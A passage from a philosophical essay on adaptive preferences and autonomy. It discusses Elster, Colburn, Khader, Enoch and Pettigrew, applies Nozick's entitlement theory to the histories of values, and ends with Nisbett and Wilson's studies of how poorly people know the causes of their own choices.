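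Elster points out a gap in his own argument. The frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations, as it may have among the American servicemen. If the 6 would have been 11 with accurate expectations, a utilitarian who discounts irrational disappointment could approve of industrialisation, and the conflict with autonomy would disappear. Elster replies that even a realistic but small chance of success can make people acutely dissatisfied, and he doubts that the case for utilitarianism should depend on such facts. The second reply is stronger, because an objection to a theory's principle needs only a possible case. But Elster says he is not fully confident in either reply.

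Mongin also found that Elster's main example of a gain in autonomy, industrialisation, fails Elster's own test, because it strictly reversed people's preferences. They preferred *x* to *y* before it and *y* to *x* afterwards. The example does satisfy his other sign, since people now want *z*, which they cannot have. Elster can reply that he relies on that sign here and never expected the reversal test to apply widely. He could also say that a reversal shows only that at least one of the two rankings may be adaptive, and that in this case it was the earlier one. But then a government can't tell from a failed test which of a person's preferences to discount.

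Mongin also objects that the example requires people before industrialisation to foresee the society to come. If nobody in 1750 could rank *y* or *z*, the figures 7 and 8 are meaningless, and ordinal utilitarians no longer face a pair of conflicting rankings. The objection doesn't affect the argument against cardinal utilitarians, which compares only the 10 with the 6.

### Colburn's account of covert influence

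Elster's argument relies on the value of autonomy, but he cannot define autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, finds circular reasoning in Elster's later book on the subject. There Elster treats autonomous desires as the desires left after removing those produced by faulty processes, so he cannot explain why those processes are faulty.

Colburn also argues that Elster's ways of separating adaptation from character planning do not work. The fact that adaptation is unconscious can't matter, since hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously and don't threaten anyone's autonomy. The difference also can't be that drives control adaptation while second-order desires control character planning. Someone who is always hungry may deliberately learn to like cheap food so that she can eat more, which is character planning even though a basic drive prompts it. Conversely,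 in an example from Marilyn Friedman, a woman's second-order desire to be an obedient wife leads her to unconsciously suppress her dislike of washing the dishes. That second-order desire may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women little.

On Colburn's account, an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. If her commitments result from covert influence, she has not decided for herself. An influence is covert if it explains a commitment only as long as the person is unaware of the influence. This gives some content to Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence, which he never fully spelled out.

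A desire that was produced covertly can persist after the person learns where it came from. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream at the interval and think they want it because it is delicious. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may still want it, but the explanation changes. Either they now have their own reasons for eating it, or they reject the desire and experience it as an unwanted craving.

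The fox is under covert influence too. He could not go on believing the grapes are sour if he realised he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The Stoic's character planning doesn't depend on ignorance in this way, since he knows what he is doing and why. So although both adjust their wants to their options, only the fox loses autonomy by doing so.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Bruckner (2011) later argued, in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with preferences that people form through covert influence.

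Lena's case shows both the advantage of Colburn's account and a difficulty for it. Suppose she could not remain indifferent to university if she realised that the closure was her only reason for not caring. Then the influence on her was covert, so Colburn's account identifies the adaptation that Elster's test missed. It also excludes the woman who deliberately trained herself to stop caring, even though she has the same rankings as Lena.

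Suppose instead that Lena knew what was happening. She watched her ambition fade and understood why, but neither encouraged the change nor managed to stop it. The closure explains her indifference without relying on her ignorance, so the influence is not covert. Yet she had no more control over the change than before. In 2011 Colburn could accept that she lacks autonomy, because he presented freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence and left open whether it was sufficient. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), he calls a preference authentic if satisfying it contributes to the person's life going well, and makes the stronger claim that preferences are authentic just in case they have no covert explanation. On that account, Lena's knowledge of the change and its cause is enough to make her indifference authentic.

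## Whether a bad origin is the fault or only a sign of one

Elster and Colburn describe how people come to want less than they otherwise would. Someone can accept their descriptions and still ask why a preference should count for less because it arose that way. According to the fault view, a bad origin disqualifies a preference even if nothing else is wrong with it. According to the evidence view, a bad origin is only a reason to suspect some other defect. For example, the person may not know what the alternatives are like, what she wants may be bad for her, or she may have had nothing better to choose. On this view, her preference counts as much as anyone's if there is no such defect.

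Most familiar cases don't help us choose between these views, because bad origins and other defects usually occur together. Ines's captors drilled her, but she also has false beliefs about eight years of her life and is about to make a promise she cannot take back. Someone who distrusts her wish could be reacting to any of these.

### A preference with no other defect

Suppose Nadia keeps the accounts at a plant nursery. She has tried gardening and has no strong feelings about it. Her employer wants enthusiastic staff, so he secretly gives her a drug that causes a lasting love of gardening. The drug doesn't change her memory, her reasoning or her other interests. The next day he confesses. Nadia checks her beliefs about gardening and finds that they are all true. The hobby is healthy and harmless, and she still prefers it even though she has the time and money for many others.

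The fault view disqualifies this preference, but the evidence view doesn't, because the drug isn't evidence of any further defect. The evidence view seems right on two of the three questions about legitimacy. Gardening will probably be good for Nadia, and nobody could justify stopping her from buying seeds.

It is less clear whether the preference is Nadia's own. On her first weekend in the garden, it is natural to say that her employer decided how she would spend it. We might be reacting to his conduct, so suppose that a contaminated batch of tea had the same effect by accident. Some of the unease remains, since Nadia still had no part in acquiring the taste. But people have no part in acquiring a liking for coriander either, and nobody calls it foreign to them. The case gives the fault view some support as a claim about authenticity, but almost none as a claim about a person's good or about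 what others must respect.

### The genetic fallacy

A critic may say that the fault view commits the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. His theory was a good one despite its strange origin.

It is a fallacy to infer that a belief is false because it has a bad source, but the source can still undermine the belief's justification. Suppose a man believes that a mushroom is edible because his field guide lists it as edible, and then learns that the author decided each entry by tossing a coin. The mushroom may well be edible, but the coin would have landed the same way if the mushroom were poisonous, so the man has lost his only reason for the belief. In general, learning about a source undermines a belief if the source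 would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and the believer has no independent support for it.

This reasoning doesn't apply directly to Nadia. Her preference for gardening over swimming is neither true nor false, so the drug cannot have been insensitive to its truth. The reasoning does apply to preferences that rest on beliefs, such as a preference for one medicine over another, and it may apply to other desires too. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, argues that desires represent their objects as good, much as beliefs represent their contents as true. David Hume and his followers deny that desires can be correct or mistaken in this way. If Forrester is right, Nadia's desire could be mistaken, and the drug would have produced it even if gardening were worthless. But she can examine gardening itself and judge whether it is worth loving. So even where the comparison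 with belief holds, it supports the evidence view, because the drug's role only gives her a reason to check.

The charge of fallacy doesn't refute the fault view, because some claims are partly about origins. Someone who says a painting isn't a Vermeer because somebody else painted it commits no fallacy. Likewise, if whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how it arose, then its origin is directly relevant to whether it is authentic. Defenders of the fault view still have to say which feature of a bad origin matters and why. David Enoch, for example, thinks it is injustice.

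### Whether adaptation explains anything

Many philosophers treat adaptive preferences as exceptions to the rule that preferences matter, and revise their theories of morality, justice or the personal good to deal with them. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that this is a mistake. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, something other than their being adaptive must explain why.

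One way to test his claim is to consider a case that involves only the adaptation. A girl who hopes to become a ballet dancer grows too tall, and over a few years she comes to prefer teaching without noticing the change. Her preference adapted to her options, as the fox's did, but hardly anyone would discount it.

Another test is to keep the process the same and change what the person wants. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon compares two women with unconsidered preferences, one to undergo genital cutting and the other not to. We may distrust only the preference for cutting. Begon adds that we may also distrust a woman's carefully reasoned choice to undergo it if she needs it to marry and needs to marry for economic security. In these examples, distrust depends on what the woman wants and what options she has.

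Begon's comparison is strong evidence about which preferences should concern a government. It is weaker evidence about whether a person is autonomous, because a woman who accepts and a woman who refuses may both be following custom without having considered the alternative. Begon still treats adaptation as a flaw in how people form preferences, and uses that account to ask when people are reliable judges of their own well-being.

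Bruckner defends adaptive preferences from the ordinary assumption that a preference gives a person some reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. Past choices and available options shape all kinds of preferences, including tastes in food and career ambitions. He therefore presumes that adaptive preferences are rational too, and lets the person's own appraisal decide which are worth pursuing. If the tall girl endorses her wish to teach when she reflects on it, it should count as much as any other ambition. Bruckner treats a fox who falsely believes that the grapes are sour as a separate case, since a false belief is a defect whatever caused it.

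He admits that endorsement needs further conditions, since someone might endorse contradictory preferences, but requiring reflection with full information would be too demanding. A harder problem for him is that thorough resignation can shape a person's appraisal of a preference as well as the preference itself. His presumption at least means that anyone who wants to discount the preference has to show that this has happened.

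*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences (2021)* replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. The fox might keep rejecting grapes as "too sour" while quietly lowering the level of sourness he objects to. If so, adaptation explains how the error arose, but the fault is still bad reasoning, which is wrong whatever causes it.

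### Contentment with disability

Disabled people report welfare no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. Begon says this surprises non-disabled people so much that it is called the disability paradox. Many disabled people also refuse cures. An observer who sees disability as a tragedy can explain away both the reports and the refusals by saying that disabled people have adapted.

Elizabeth Barnes, whom Begon quotes, warns that models of adaptive preference can "entrench pre-existing biases" when people misapply them. Suppose a deaf woman prefers to remain deaf. Her circumstances shaped that preference, but a hearing man's circumstances also shaped his dread of deafness, and he has never lived without hearing. The influence of circumstances therefore cannot show which of them is right. An observer who discounts only the woman's preference does so because he already believes that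 deafness is bad, so he cannot then cite her adaptation as support for that belief.

Begon also warns that if we accept every report of contentment, we could miss mistreatment whenever its victims don't complain. Her solution is to ask what someone is using the preference for. A person can judge her own well-being reliably without being a reliable guide to what society owes her. For example, a wheelchair user who rarely thinks about her town's lack of ramps may be right that her life is going well, but the town may still owe her ramps.

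### Jayamma and Vasanti

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that deprivation can deform preferences, so satisfying preferences cannot be the measure of how well people are doing. Jayamma, one of the poor Indian women she describes, hauled bricks at a kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, and in Nussbaum's telling did not waste energy getting upset about what she could not change. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her.

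Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that either woman had a deformed preference. Baber distinguishes preferring something from craving it. On her definition, a person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after due deliberation with all the relevant information. A dieter may lose her craving for cheese and still prefer it to tofu, since she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight. Similarly, Jayamma would have taken a better job if offered one. She had only stopped feeling frustrated about lacking a job she reasonably believed she could not get.

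Baber ranks Vasanti's preferences as follows:

1. a home and no beatings;
2. a home and occasional beatings;
3. no home and no beatings.

Vasanti believed that she could have only the second or the third, so she stayed. She had good grounds for this belief, but it was false. Her family took her back, against custom, and she left her husband. On Baber's reading, Jayamma lacked an option, whereas Vasanti had one she didn't know about. Both women were badly off by their own preferences, so helping them doesn't require overruling those preferences.

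For contrast, Baber describes the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that in such a situation a person's values and morals change. The hostages weren't eager to escape when they had the chance, so Baber concludes that their preferences really had changed. She thinks such changes are rare, both among poor women and among people in general.

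Baber is persuasive about Vasanti, since nothing suggests that Vasanti ever stopped minding the beatings. Baber's general argument is weaker. She infers that women preferred better conditions all along because they took them when they could. But Elster expects an adaptive preference to reverse when the missing option becomes available, so a woman whose preference had adapted would take them too. Baber's definition also settles part of the dispute in advance. If a person's preference is what she would choose with all relevant information, then ignorance can't be the source of a bad preference and can only hide a good one.

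Baber's evidence about attitudes to violence is open to a similar doubt. She reports that the share of women in Nigeria who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. She suspects that many of the women who had approved were describing the local rules, or knew of no others. That is plausible, because education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting such violence. But education can change what people value as well as what they know. Either explanation is compatible with the evidence view, which only requires a defect other than the origin.

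### Judging preferences by basic flourishing

Serene Khader judges whether a preference is defective by its effect on the person's life. In *Adaptive Preferences*, she defines adaptive preferences as deficits in well-being, because she thinks calling them deficits in autonomy encourages others to discount the perspectives of deprived people. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* examines three procedural theories of autonomy and finds each implausible, unsuited to development work or morally objectionable.

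On Khader's account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that do not support such flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. A woman's preference for eating last and least, formed because she has only ever seen women do so, could meet all three conditions. Nadia's preference doesn't, because gardening does her no harm. The origin of a preference is part of Khader's definition, but a bad origin alone does not make a preference troubling.

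Any such account needs a standard of flourishing, and other people may then use their own ideals to overrule the person. The same worry applies to Nussbaum's account. In *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) describes it as perfectionist, meaning that it counts some ways of living as good for people whether or not they prefer them. Clara, for example, is going to give up her career and most contact with her family, and a generous list of the elements of a good life might include both. If so, the list counts against a choice that she made knowing what it involved.

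Khader can reply that her standard covers only basic flourishing and allows for different cultures' ideas of a good life. She also exempts preferences that a person would keep in better conditions, which may cover Clara, who knows the alternatives and still wants to join. But this exemption is hard to justify by well-being alone, because a harmful preference does the same damage whether or not the person would keep it. The natural reason to exempt a preference the person would keep is that it is really their own, and that reason concerns autonomy. The exemption is still non-historical, because it depends on what the person would want in better conditions and not on how they came to want it.

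### The desire machine

In Forrester's thought experiment, minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. Since she approves of whatever happens, she loses any motive to act and becomes lethargic. It seems clear that this would not be good for her. Yet she lives in the real world and gets everything she wants, her desires may be perfectly coherent, and nobody has deceived her. A historicist can argue that if her present state has no defect, the fault must lie in the surgery.

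Forrester designed the case as a problem for the theory that a person's good consists in satisfying her desires. He first asks whether, on this theory, we can judge changes of desire by the desires alone. If we judge by a person's earlier desires, almost every change is a mistake, and adults should have kept their childhood desires. If we judge by her later desires, she should acquire ones that are easy to satisfy. She should take up woodworking instead of hoping to go to Mars or, better still, want whatever is already the case. Requiring new desires to cohere with old ones would rule out the surgery, but it would also rule out much of growing up.

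A historical condition seems to do better, because it can rule out values produced by surgery without ruling out those produced by growing up. However, Mele's condition makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, as anyone who chooses to enter the machine has done. To give the historicist the best case, suppose instead that someone operates on the woman while she is asleep.

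We can then keep the resulting desires and change their origin. A philosopher might reflect freely for decades and come to want everything that happens, and a child might be born wanting it. Nobody has bypassed their capacities or displaced their values. But both welcome every famine and injustice, and neither tries to change anything. Their lives seem as poor as the patient's. We can also keep the operation and change the desires, so that the patient wakes with a warm interest in her neighbours and a wish to be useful to them. She has a serious grievance against the surgeon, but her life may go well.

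These variations suggest that the machine makes a person's life worse because of what it makes her want. Forrester's explanation is that attitudes can fit their objects or fail to. Fear fits what is dangerous, and desire fits what is good. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to a person's well-being. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on measure how fitting each of her *n* satisfied desires is, her well-being is

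*W* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ.

Suppose a person outside the machine has 10 satisfied desires, each with a fittingness of 0.8, for a score of 8. A person who leaves the machine with 100 satisfied desires, each with a fittingness of 0.05, scores 5. But with 200 such desires she would score 10, more than the first person, and someone who wants everything that happens has very many desires. Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may still add something. To keep his verdict, he needs to give the worst desires no weight or negative weight, or to limit how much many trivial satisfactions can add together.

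His explanation also requires a standard that does not come from the person's own desires, and he accepts that he must therefore give up pure subjectivism about well-being. The standard can still vary with the individual, since dog food is fitting for his dog to want but not for him. Someone who rejects all such standards may prefer to blame the surgery, but she must then say that the philosopher who reasoned his way into the same state is doing very well.

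Historicists have a better case if they give up the claim about well-being and keep the one about authenticity. The patient who wakes up caring about her neighbours is in Nadia's position, except that the change affects much more of her life. Her new concerns may be fitting and may make her happy, but we can still reasonably doubt that she is governing herself when she first acts on them.

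## Values as holdings that can be justly or unjustly acquired

Suppose a surgeon who has no right to operate on a sleeping patient does so anyway, and the operation gives her a new concern for her neighbours. The wrong done to her may be part of why we doubt that the concern is her own. A tumour could have given her the same concern, through the same changes in her brain, without anyone wronging her. The two histories differ under an entitlement condition, because it depends on whether each step in acquiring a value was permissible and whether anyone repaired the wrongful steps.

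The model for such a condition is a theory of property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the justice of people's holdings, the things they own, depends on how they came to own them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* sets out his three principles:

- just acquisition, which covers how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before;
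- just transfer, which covers how ownership may pass from one person to another;
- rectification, which covers what must happen after someone has taken a holding unjustly.

Nozick contrasted these with end-state principles, on which a distribution's figures alone determine whether it is just. A utilitarian may prefer that three people have incomes of 4, 22 and 13 rather than 12, 10 and 9, because the total is higher. But the figures do not show that the person with 4 is the slave of the person with 22. Non-historical conditions on values resemble end-state principles, since nothing in Ines's present mind shows what her captors did.

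Elster ended his 1982 chapter by saying that he had been arguing against end-state principles in Nozick's sense, and he compared the history of wants with the history of transfers in Nozick's theory. He did not say what it would be to acquire a want justly. David Enoch, whose view comes closest to an entitlement condition, also borrows from Nozick, but from a 1969 essay on coercion. Neither applies Nozick's three principles to values.

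### A tumour and a lie

Suppose a tumour gives Ruth a passion for collecting clocks. Under Mele's condition, the passion is not authentic, because it bypassed her capacities and she cannot get rid of it. An entitlement condition gives no ground for objecting to it, because nobody wronged her.

Suppose instead that Ruth's uncle tells her, falsely, that her grandmother hid refugees during a war. The story inspires her to volunteer with refugees, and she comes to value the work for reasons unrelated to her grandmother. Her uncle wronged her by lying, so her history contains a wrong that somebody ought to repair. But the lie influenced her through her powers of assessment, and she could give up the work if she thought it pointless.

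The work with refugees seems more Ruth's own than the clocks do, which counts against using an entitlement condition to decide which values are authentic. The condition is better at identifying who owes her something. Her uncle owes her the truth and an apology, but nobody owes her an apology for the tumour.

A defender could make the condition stricter. G. A. Cohen objected to Nozick with the example of a rolling pin that rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen, where the neighbour innocently takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour does not own the pin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Nozick's behalf that a just transfer must be of a kind that gives someone a title, and an accident is not. Similarly, a defender could say that a tumour gives Ruth no title to her passion. But he would then have to say what does give people titles to their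 values. If they must accept a value on reflection to have a title to it, the regress of origins returns with a child's first values. The weaker version, which only rules out wrongful steps, avoids this problem.

### Preferences that injustice has shaped

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) defends a condition of the weaker kind. He considers a woman in a patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who endorses doing so at every level. Frankfurt's theory implies her preference is autonomous. Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes.

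Enoch does not think the fault lies in what the woman wants. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it of her, and her preference could be autonomous. Conversely, if someone used unjust means to turn a person's bad preference into a good one, the new preference would not be fully autonomous. Enoch also rejects accounts that describe a preference's history in morally neutral terms. He doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without moral concepts, and he wants an explanation of why the items on a list of bad influences belong there.

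He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person who has it shaped it in the appropriate way. Nobody wronged Elster's fox, so he has no such deficit, though other things may be wrong with him. But suppose the fox was entitled to the grapes and could reach them, and Aesop took them away because he needed a story. If the fox then stopped wanting grapes, his new preference would be less than fully autonomous.

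The words "in the appropriate way" exclude cases in which the injustice is incidental. If kidnappers hold a man for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, he may come to love playing it and still love it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this love, but the fact that the kidnapping was unjust has little to do with why he likes the piano. Enoch admits that he cannot fully define the right kind of causal connection.

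He treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped a preference, the less autonomous that preference is. He uses this to answer the worry that hardly any preferences are autonomous if injustice is common. He thinks many may be less than fully autonomous, but that this is a fact about politics, not a defect in his theory.

Enoch separates living by one's own deep commitments, which he calls nonalienation, from having the final say, which he calls sovereignty. The hungry woman still has the final say about what she eats. But because the commitment she acts on resulted from injustice, Enoch concludes that the usual autonomy-based reason against interfering with her weakens and may disappear. He calls this conclusion dangerous and limits it. A lack of autonomy is not itself a reason to interfere, and the conclusion does not apply to someone who,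 like Vasanti, chooses the best of the bad options she believes she has. Taking that option away would add to the injustice, although choosing it doesn't mean she consented to having only bad options.

### Counterexamples and a threat of circularity

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who values doing everything for himself. He cannot stop the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with others so much that he would choose it even if he could defeat the homophobia by himself. This preference seems to be his own even though oppression produced it.

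Enoch cannot easily treat the oppression as incidental, like the kidnapping, because the man joined the group to fight that oppression. Enoch could say that the man later made the preference his own by endorsing it, which Enoch allows. But it is hard to find a time when the preference was not already the man's own.

Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's account risks being circular. He imagines a society where women's roles involve caring for others, while men's roles reward pursuing their own interests. Each sex comes to want the roles open to it, neither wants anything extreme, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive.

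Enoch accepts that the injustice cannot be the same loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain, so he needs to find it elsewhere. One possibility is "second-order" domination, which an abstract in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) argues exists when some social groups have disproportionate influence over how adaptive preferences form. These groups resemble a benevolent monarch who stops her subjects from dominating one another but dominates them all herself. If men control the schools and decide which roles women may have, this is unjust even if the women like the result. If no group has such power, it is less clear that Enoch should want to condemn the society.

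Medical choices raise a more practical difficulty. Symons and Pennings (2022), in *Respect for autonomy in medical ethics*, describe a woman who asks for repeated cosmetic treatment because she has absorbed the idea that older women are ugly. They also describe patients who refuse life-extending treatment that would leave them disabled, because they have absorbed prejudices against disabled people. If such preferences are not autonomous, a doctor who declines to act on them does not violate the patient's autonomy. Symons and Pennings (2024), in *First among equals?*, reply that it is very hard to draw a principled line between these preferences and normal ones, especially one that clinicians could use.

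Symons and Pennings's examples are difficult for Enoch even if the doctor knows the whole history, because Enoch usually requires that the person who has the preference was herself wronged. Prejudice against disabled people wrongs disabled people, but a patient who absorbed it while she was healthy may not have been one of its victims. Enoch would have to say that her society also wronged her by misleading her about disabled lives. That is plausible if it hid the truth from her, but less so if she only shared a common mistake. Symons and Pennings recommend that clinicians be cautious about satisfying preferences that rest on injustice, and that respect for autonomy never completely override the other principles of medical ethics. Clinicians can follow both recommendations without a sharp line between preferences that rest on injustice and those that don't.

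### What makes an upbringing just

Nozick's principle of acquisition presupposes an owner who exists before she acquires anything. But a child is not a chooser before she has any values. A post on the BMJ's *Before we judge the preference* (2026) similarly says that adaptive preferences "do not arise within a ready-made chooser". So whether a child's first values were justly acquired must depend on how other people treated her.

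Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future gives one standard. Adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to exercise them, and they violate these rights if they close off important choices in advance. Clara's parents would not have violated them by taking her to church every week, but they would have by keeping her out of school so that she could never manage outside a religious community. Every upbringing closes some futures, though. A girl who spends her childhood practicing the violin, for example, will probably not become a gymnast. The standard must therefore be that enough futures remain open, and people will disagree about how many are enough.

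Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers also judge a way of instilling values by its effect on the future adult, asking whether it allows the child to become morally responsible for what she does. JoJo's upbringing fails this test if Wolf is right that it destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. Raising a child in an unusual faith can pass it.

Unlike the displacement condition, standards like these also cover *Walden Two*. Its founder may wrong the children by making sure they never want another life.

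Another of Pettigrew's cases seems to show that an unjust upbringing can produce autonomous values. In it, a society believes that men have innate moral wisdom, so nobody criticises or restrains boys. Girls have plenty of freedom, but adults correct them when they are selfish or cruel. The women grow up with sound values and the men with bad ones. Pettigrew regards the society as unjust to women, but he is reluctant to say that their preferences lack any autonomy.

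An entitlement condition can agree with Pettigrew if it applies separately to each step by which the values were acquired. Correcting a cruel child is permissible, even if these adults correct only girls and do so for an insulting reason. The boys, as Pettigrew suggests, did not get the moral education they were owed. On this reading, the injustice shaped the men's values more than the women's.

### Permissible influence

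A mother who gives her daughter a love of music keeps her own, whereas someone who transfers property gives it up. A principle of transfer for values is therefore a principle about influence. Transferring property normally requires both parties' informed and voluntary agreement, but people pick up enthusiasms from friends without agreeing to anything. A more plausible principle for values would permit ordinary influence and forbid lies, threats and secret tampering.

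Even a forbidden influence can lead to a value that deserves respect. In his post on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from their partner and an unjust society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective.

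Pettigrew contrasts Holt with someone whose family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. She became sincerely self-denying, because a person who really has the required preferences will not slip up and be punished. If she offers a guest an ornament from her shelf, the guest does some wrong by accepting it. Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room and support each process gives the person's own agency. Threats give it little room, while a society that teaches only one view of what is valuable gives it some room but withholds the alternatives a person needs to use it. Holt had no fair choice about becoming a parent, but paid close attention to the child and was then free to make up their own mind.

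This explanation also fits the activist, who learned the worth of collective work by doing it. But it depends on how the influence worked, and the injustice alone does not distinguish Holt from the self-denying host. So an entitlement condition needs a causal condition to identify which wrongs affect the resulting value.

Matija Franklin and co-authors propose respecting people's preferences about how their preferences change. They apply the idea to recommender systems, which select what people see on video, shopping and social media sites. A user might be happy for such a system to develop her taste in jazz but not to make her crave angry political clips. Her wishes about these changes could play the role that agreement plays in transferring property.

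These wishes have histories too, and Ines's captors may have shaped hers. Consulting the wishes a person had before the influence began would be better, but a young child has none, and adults cannot foresee every change. Some influences are also legitimate even when they go against a person's earlier wishes. A bigot may want never to lose his prejudices, but his neighbour does him no wrong by arguing with him openly and changing his mind. The proposal is most convincing for influences that people cannot easily notice or answer, including many from recommender systems.

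### Restoring someone who has changed

On one account of rectification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ralf Bader, people should move from their present holdings to the holdings that would have arisen justly. For Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, these would be the values she would now have if he had left her alone. A week after the brainwashing, those are probably the values she had before it. Twenty years later, nobody can know what they would be, because they would depend on the friends she would have made and the books she would have read.

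Even a week later, Beth does not want her old values back. Anyone who restored them by a second brainwashing would treat the present Beth as the dean treated the earlier one. Stealing a painting doesn't usually change what its owner wants, so if she lets the thief keep it, she is deciding by her own standards. But the dean removed the standards by which Beth would have objected, so her contentment does not cancel her claim against him.

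If Beth, like Ines, is still the same person she was before her values changed, she can have a claim against the dean, and he can owe her something other than her old values. He can tell her what he did, give her time away from work and pay for help if she decides to change. He should also give up whatever he gained from her extra hours. These measures would give her back some control over her values without choosing them for her.

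Enoch allows for later endorsement, which suggests how a person might complete the repair herself. She may have to endorse her preference while understanding that injustice shaped it. Enoch adds that her motives for endorsing it should not have the same defect. Beth could do this if the brainwashers left her deepest values intact, but Ines may not be able to if every standard she would use came from the drill.

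In that case full repair may be impossible, and her history may become a poor guide to how others should treat her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to Nozick's view of the state. Suppose people seize a government built on murder and plunder, then have a change of heart and use its power only to protect rights. Its legitimacy seems to depend mainly on how it acts now. After decades in the community, with friends and duties there, Ines may likewise have a strong claim to stay, whatever her captors did.

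### When the history is unknown

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick conceded that because people often lack the information to trace past injustices, a patterned rule, one that distributes holdings according to some overall pattern, might roughly approximate rectification. If victims of injustice usually end up worse off, and the worst-off people are the most likely to be victims or their descendants, that rule might be to make the worst-off group in society as well off as possible. This resembles a principle of John Rawls's that Nozick otherwise opposed.

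The equivalent for values would be a non-historical test, used when a person's history is unknown. Others might check whether she knows about alternatives, can consider criticism and would keep her preference in better conditions. The test is useful only if wrongful influence usually makes people fail at least one of these checks. Ines and Beth pass them all, but philosophers designed their cases that way, and real indoctrinators may be less thorough.

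However, mistakes would be more serious with values than with money. A poor person whom nobody wronged is better off if she receives a payment meant for victims, but officials wrong a woman whom nobody indoctrinated if they discount her sincere wishes. A safer equivalent would be to give everyone in a badly treated group better options, such as schooling, an income of their own and a real chance to leave. A government can do this without deciding which woman's wish to eat last is her own. Enoch similarly thinks that states should provide the conditions for an autonomous life and prevent the injustices that shape people's preferences.

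## What people know about the causes of their own values

A government can widen people's options without knowing anyone's history, but a person who wants to apply a historical condition to her own values needs to know her own. Clara, for example, may seem better placed than anyone to know hers, since she lived through all eight years. She would have to answer up to four questions, depending on the condition.

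| Question | Kind of fact | What Clara would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| When did the value arise? | Past | When her liking for silence became a lasting attitude |
| What caused it? | Past, though the evidence for it is often counterfactual | Whether the reading, the trial stays or something else made the difference |
| Was her capacity to assess it engaged? | Past; counterfactual if she never noticed the change | Whether she weighed the value as it grew, or would have resisted its growth if she had noticed |
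| What would she have valued otherwise? | Counterfactual | Whether she would want this life if she had never gone on a trial stay |

Clara can probably give a rough answer to the first question from memory. The second is harder to answer than it looks, because psychologists have found that people often misidentify the causes of choices they made only seconds earlier.

### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 people in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

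In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tasks, memorising a relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said things like their mothers used Tide or they liked the box.

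People also credit influences that had no effect. A group of 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a baby drowns. Some had a version that described her messy crib, and 86 percent of them said the description increased the extract's emotional impact. But students who read the extract without the description found it just as moving.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, not by observing what happened in their minds. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the causes equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at her interview, and asked the women how each detail had affected their ratings. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports had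 a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For ratings of how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other people, who read only a summary and guessed how such details would affect their own ratings, were about as accurate as the women on every rating.

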